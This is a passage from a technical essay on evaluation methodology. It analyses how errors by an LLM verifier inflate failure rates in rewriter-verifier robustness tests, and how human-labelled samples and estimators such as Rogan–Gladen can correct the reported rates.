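On each attempt, the loop records a genuine failure with probability r, records a false failure with probability q, or moves on. A genuine failure is a wrong answer to an approved rewrite that kept the original question's meaning. A false failure occurs when the rewriter changes the meaning, the verifier approves the rewrite, and the target's answer doesn't match the answer key.

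If every attempt has the same chances and no attempt affects another, the loop gets through M attempts without recording a failure with probability (1 − q − r)^M. It follows that

reported failure rate = 1 − (1 − q − r)^M

false share of recorded failures = q / (q + r)

Suppose the rewriter changes the meaning in 20% of its rewrites, the verifier approves 10% of those, and the target's answer differs from the original answer on 90% of the changed questions that are approved. Then q = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, slightly under 2% per attempt. The table uses this value with 15 attempts, MASTER's usual limit. The three percentages are assumptions, although the last fits Liu and colleagues' estimate that changing one number leaves the answer the same in around 10% of problems.

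| Genuine failures per attempt (r) | Reported failure rate | Rate with a perfect verifier | False share of recorded failures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 84.8% | 79.4% | 15% |
| 3% | 52.2% | 36.7% | 38% |
| 1% | 34.7% | 14.0% | 64% |
| 0% | 23.8% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but its errors matter more as the target improves. A better target makes fewer real mistakes, so r falls, but q stays about the same because even a correct answer to a changed question doesn't match the old key. A target that never makes a mistake still appears to fail on almost a quarter of the questions.

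Missed meaning changes also shrink the measured differences between models. With a perfect verifier, the target in the first row would fail 5.7 times as often as the one in the third, but its reported failure rate is only 2.4 times as high.

A false approval rate of 10% is not especially pessimistic. SECA's checker approved about 25% of the rewrites that its first annotator judged to have changed the meaning, and the judges' false approval rates in *Same Change, Different Meaning* ranged from 0% to 79%, depending on the model and the test condition. At 25%, the flawless target's reported failure rate would be about 50%.

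The human checks of MASTER suggest a much lower q. A precision of 97.5% means one false failure for every 39 genuine ones. But that ratio depends on the target as well as the verifier. If genuine failures were ten times rarer and false ones just as common, there would be ten false failures for every 39 genuine ones, and precision would drop to about 80%. Hou and colleagues do not report precision for each target separately, so their figure may be too high for the strongest models they tested.

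### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

The same problem occurs in resampling, where a model writes solutions until an automatic check accepts one. A wrong solution that passes the check corresponds to a false failure in the rewriter-verifier loop. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that drawing more samples does not make the check less likely to accept a wrong solution, so accuracy has an upper limit no matter how much computing power is available.

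Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the ceiling. If a is the chance that a solution is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, then the chance of ending up with a correct solution after N independent tries is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In a rewriter-verifier loop, a becomes r and s becomes q + r, so the formula approaches r / (q + r) as the number of attempts grows. If r is 1%, the loop would end on a genuine failure for at most 36% of the questions and, with enough attempts, on a false one for the other 64%. Raising the budget from 15 attempts to 50 would increase the reported failure rate from 34.7% to 75.8%, but the ratio of genuine to false failures would stay the same.

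Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect on short programming tasks. They had models write at least 200 solutions per task, accepted those that passed the tests in a benchmark called HumanEval, and ran the accepted solutions through a larger set of hidden tests. The weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those accepted. The same thing should happen in a robustness test when the target model is strong. A strong target produces few genuine failures, just as a weak model writes few correct solutions, so errors make up more of what the verifier accepts.

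The researchers also found that it was best to stop after five or fewer attempts with all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, when the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one.

Testers can apply similar reasoning to a loop. If recording a false failure does c times as much harm as finding a genuine one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while r is greater than c × q. With the assumed q of 1.8%, more attempts are worthwhile for a target with an r of 10% as long as c is below about 5.6. For a target with an r of 1%, another attempt does more harm than good even if c is only 1.

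### Where independence fails

The formulas assume that all questions are equally easy to turn into failures. When they are not, repeated attempts find fewer failures than you would expect from the average failure rate. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have had a 96% chance of solving a given problem at least once in ten tries. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. MASTER's failure rates also rose less with a larger budget than they would have if the attempts were independent.

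If some questions are more likely than others to produce a genuine failure, the reported failure rate is lower than if all were equally likely to at the same average, but a larger share of the recorded failures is false. Suppose r, the chance of a genuine failure per attempt, is 19% on half of the questions and 1% on the other half, and q is still 1.8% on all of them. The average r is 10%, as in the first row of the table, but the reported rate after 15 attempts is 65.8% instead of 84.8%, and 23% of the recorded failures are false instead of 15%.

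False failures make up a larger share of the failures recorded on later attempts. In this example, the share rises from 15% on the first attempt to 48% on the 15th, because by then most of the remaining questions are ones the target handles well. Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern in their experiments, where models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and wrong solutions were more likely to pass on the hard tasks that remained. The share of false results rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

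*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics. Automatic scoring wrongly counted solutions as correct more often on harder benchmarks, and drawing more samples did not close the gap between automatic and manual scoring.

The verifier's errors may also be concentrated in a few questions, which has the opposite effect on the false share. If q were 18% on one question in ten and zero on the rest, the reported failure rate for a flawless target would be 9.5% instead of 23.8%. Feedback also breaks independence, because a rewriter that is told a change was rejected may avoid that change or make it harder to detect next time. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing how the error grows than for estimating its size in a particular study.

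A verifier can also repeat an error when a tester calls it several times on the same rewrite and takes a majority vote. Voting can even lower precision if most calls are wrong about the same rewrites. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Majority voting lowered the precision that judges could reach on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

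### Whether false rejections make the results conservative

Hou and colleagues argue that their results are a "conservative upper bound on model capability". They chose a verifier with high precision and accepted that it might reject some sound rewrites. They reason that because those rejections can hide real failures, the targets are if anything less robust than reported, and verifier errors cannot explain the gaps they found.

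The first part of this argument is correct, but false rejections do nothing to the false failures that the verifier has already let through.

The reported rate can be too high or too low, depending on which kind of verifier error is more common. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 30% of the rewrites that would have been genuine failures. If the target would fail on 10% of attempts, these rejections lower the per-attempt failure rate by 3 percentage points, while false failures raise it by 1.8. The reported rate is then 74.9%, below the 79.4% that a perfect verifier would find, even though about a fifth of the recorded failures are false.

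If the target would fail on only 1% of attempts, rejecting genuine failures removes 0.3 percentage points from that rate, while false failures still add 1.8. Over repeated attempts, the reported failure rate is 31.6%, more than twice the 14.0% it would be with a perfect verifier. Even if the verifier rejected every genuine failure, the reported rate would be 23.8% from false failures alone.

The evidence for the claim is therefore MASTER's measured precision, not its false rejections. Precision was about 98%, so few of the sampled failures were false, and verifier errors cannot explain the high failure rates of the weaker targets. Extending this argument to the strongest targets would require a separate human check.

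### Correcting the rate with human labels

A tester can correct the reported rate without knowing q or r. The procedure is to draw a random sample of the rewrites that the loop recorded as failures and have people judge whether each one kept its meaning and whether the target's answer was really wrong. The share that passes both checks is the precision, and

corrected failure rate = reported failure rate × precision

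The annotators need to read only the recorded failures, because only these can count toward the confirmed total. If they check the answer as well as the meaning, they also remove cases where the verifier misread a correct answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* applies the same correction to tests of whether attacks make a model produce harmful responses, and reports that the correction can considerably change how effective an attack appears.

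The table shows how different levels of precision would affect a reported rate of 64%, which MASTER found for Llama 3 on 300 GSM8K questions.

| Precision | Corrected failure rate | Confirmed failures out of 300 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 62.7% | 188 |
| 77% | 49.3% | 148 |
| 68% | 43.5% | 131 |

Only the first row comes close to correcting MASTER's result. The other two rows use the precision of SECA's checker according to Liang and colleagues' two annotators, who judged rewrites of different questions by a stricter standard. These rows illustrate how much a failure rate could change if its verifier were less precise.

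The interval for the corrected rate should account for sampling error in both the questions and the human labels. For a reported rate of 64% on 300 questions and a precision of 117 out of 120, as in the second human check of MASTER, the interval is about 57% to 68%. Most of its width comes from the limited number of questions. With only 31 labels and a precision of 77%, the interval for the precision alone would be about 60% to 89%. A tester needs about 250 labels to estimate a precision near 80% to within 5 points.

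The sample also has to come from the results it is meant to correct. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, likewise advises testing automatic judges on what a search produces. In a loop, the sample should include both early and late attempts, since false failures are likely to be more common among late ones.

### Why early stopping makes the corrected rate too low

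The corrected rate, which is the reported rate multiplied by the precision, counts a question as passed if its recorded failure was false. But the loop stopped searching once it recorded that failure, and a later attempt might have found a genuine one. The corrected rate is therefore a low estimate of the failure rate the same loop would have found with a perfect verifier.

| Genuine failures per attempt (r) | Reported failure rate | Corrected failure rate | Rate with a perfect verifier |
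|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 84.8% | 71.9% | 79.4% |
| 1% | 34.7% | 12.4% | 14.0% |

If the verifier never rejects a rewording that keeps the meaning, the failure rate with a perfect verifier lies between the corrected rate and the reported one. When annotators reject a recorded failure, a tester can narrow this range by resuming the search on that question with the attempts left in the budget. Annotators then have to check every new failure that the resumed search records.

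The loop could also use all its attempts and save every approved failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several responses that the judge has flagged for each test item, because this makes evaluations more reliable. In a rewriter-verifier loop, people could then confirm a question as failed if any of its saved rewrites was valid. However, easy questions, which now take a few attempts, would each take all 15.

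Early stopping also makes it difficult to compare verifiers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that in tests of models' safety rules, an evaluator that determines when to stop also affects which responses a second evaluator assesses. Similarly, a second verifier that is given only the final rewrites can't check the ones that the first wrongly rejected. To compare the two fairly, a tester has to save all the rewrites and give both verifiers the same set.

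### Corrections based on the verifier's error rates

Other methods start from how often a judge makes each kind of mistake. The best known is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and corrects the results of imperfect diagnostic tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the judge detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other cases that it wrongly counts as true. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it marks 60% of a model's answers as correct, the estimated accuracy is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%.

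Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compare the Rogan–Gladen estimator with several other methods, including one based on precision. They show that a precision measured on one set of answers gives a biased correction on another set if the true share of correct answers differs between them. The Rogan–Gladen estimator stays accurate despite this difference if the judge's two error rates are the same on both sets. In a loop, therefore, a precision measured with a weak target should not be used to correct the results for a strong one.

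The Rogan–Gladen estimator is harder to apply to a loop's failure rate, because the rate is measured over whole searches while the verifier judges single rewrites. In the example with r at 1%, the verifier approves 10% of changed rewrites. Using 10% as the FPR and 100% as the TPR would lower the reported failure rate from 34.7% to 27.4%, which is still almost twice the true rate of 14.0%.

The FPR in the formula must be the chance that a search with no genuine failures records a false one. In this example that chance is 23.8%, which gives a result of 14.2%, almost exactly the right answer. Measuring it would require questions on which the target is known to answer every valid rewrite correctly, so labelling the recorded failures is more practical.

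*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains a method that combines a large set of judge verdicts with a small set that people have also labelled. In its simplest form, the method takes the average of the judge's verdicts and adds the average difference between the human labels and the verdicts on the small set. When it is used to count confirmed failures in a loop, people and the verifier can disagree only about recorded failures, so it subtracts the share of questions with a false failure from the recorded failure rate. On average, this gives the same result as multiplying that rate by the precision.

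All these corrections require human labels, and the corrected estimate is not always more precise than one made from the same number of human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for the judges, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

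Sharing labels between models saves work but can reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges could tell right answers from wrong ones when two models answered the same questions. The measure was Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3.

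The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by J, so a J of 0.09 magnifies any error about elevenfold. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, a correction that used the same labels for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model, with a confidence interval, before using the same labels for both. A tester who compares two targets in a loop should likewise measure precision separately for each.

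### What to report

A failure rate means little without the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which succeeds at least once about 60% of the time within 90 attempts and 98% within 400, even though the target is equally robust in both cases.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. In 2020, for example, Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's apparent advantage over an older attack came from its looser checks on meaning.

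For readers to interpret a loop's failure rate and compare it with others, a study should give:

- the rule for what counts as the same question, including whether a rewrite may add irrelevant details
- the models used as rewriter, verifier and target, with their full instructions and temperatures
- how the original questions were chosen, and how many the target first answered correctly
- the attempt budget, the stopping rule, and the number of failures found on each attempt
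- how many rewrites the verifier approved and rejected
- the verifier's precision for each target, with the size of the human sample, how the researchers drew it, and how often the annotators agreed
- the false approval rate, measured on changed rewrites that include some the verifier rejected
- the reported and corrected failure rates, both with confidence intervals
- the failure rate when the target answers the original question the same number of times
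- the saved rewrites and the target's answers, so that others can check them

Counting the failures on each attempt takes no extra work and shows how much of the result depends on a large budget of attempts. If the loop made its attempts one after another, readers can also use these counts to work out the failure rate for a smaller budget and compare it with the rate from a study that allowed fewer attempts.

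The false approval rate takes the most work to measure, but it is worth measuring on a small sample because precision alone is not enough to predict how the same verifier will perform with another target model or rewriter. Precision is enough to correct an existing result.
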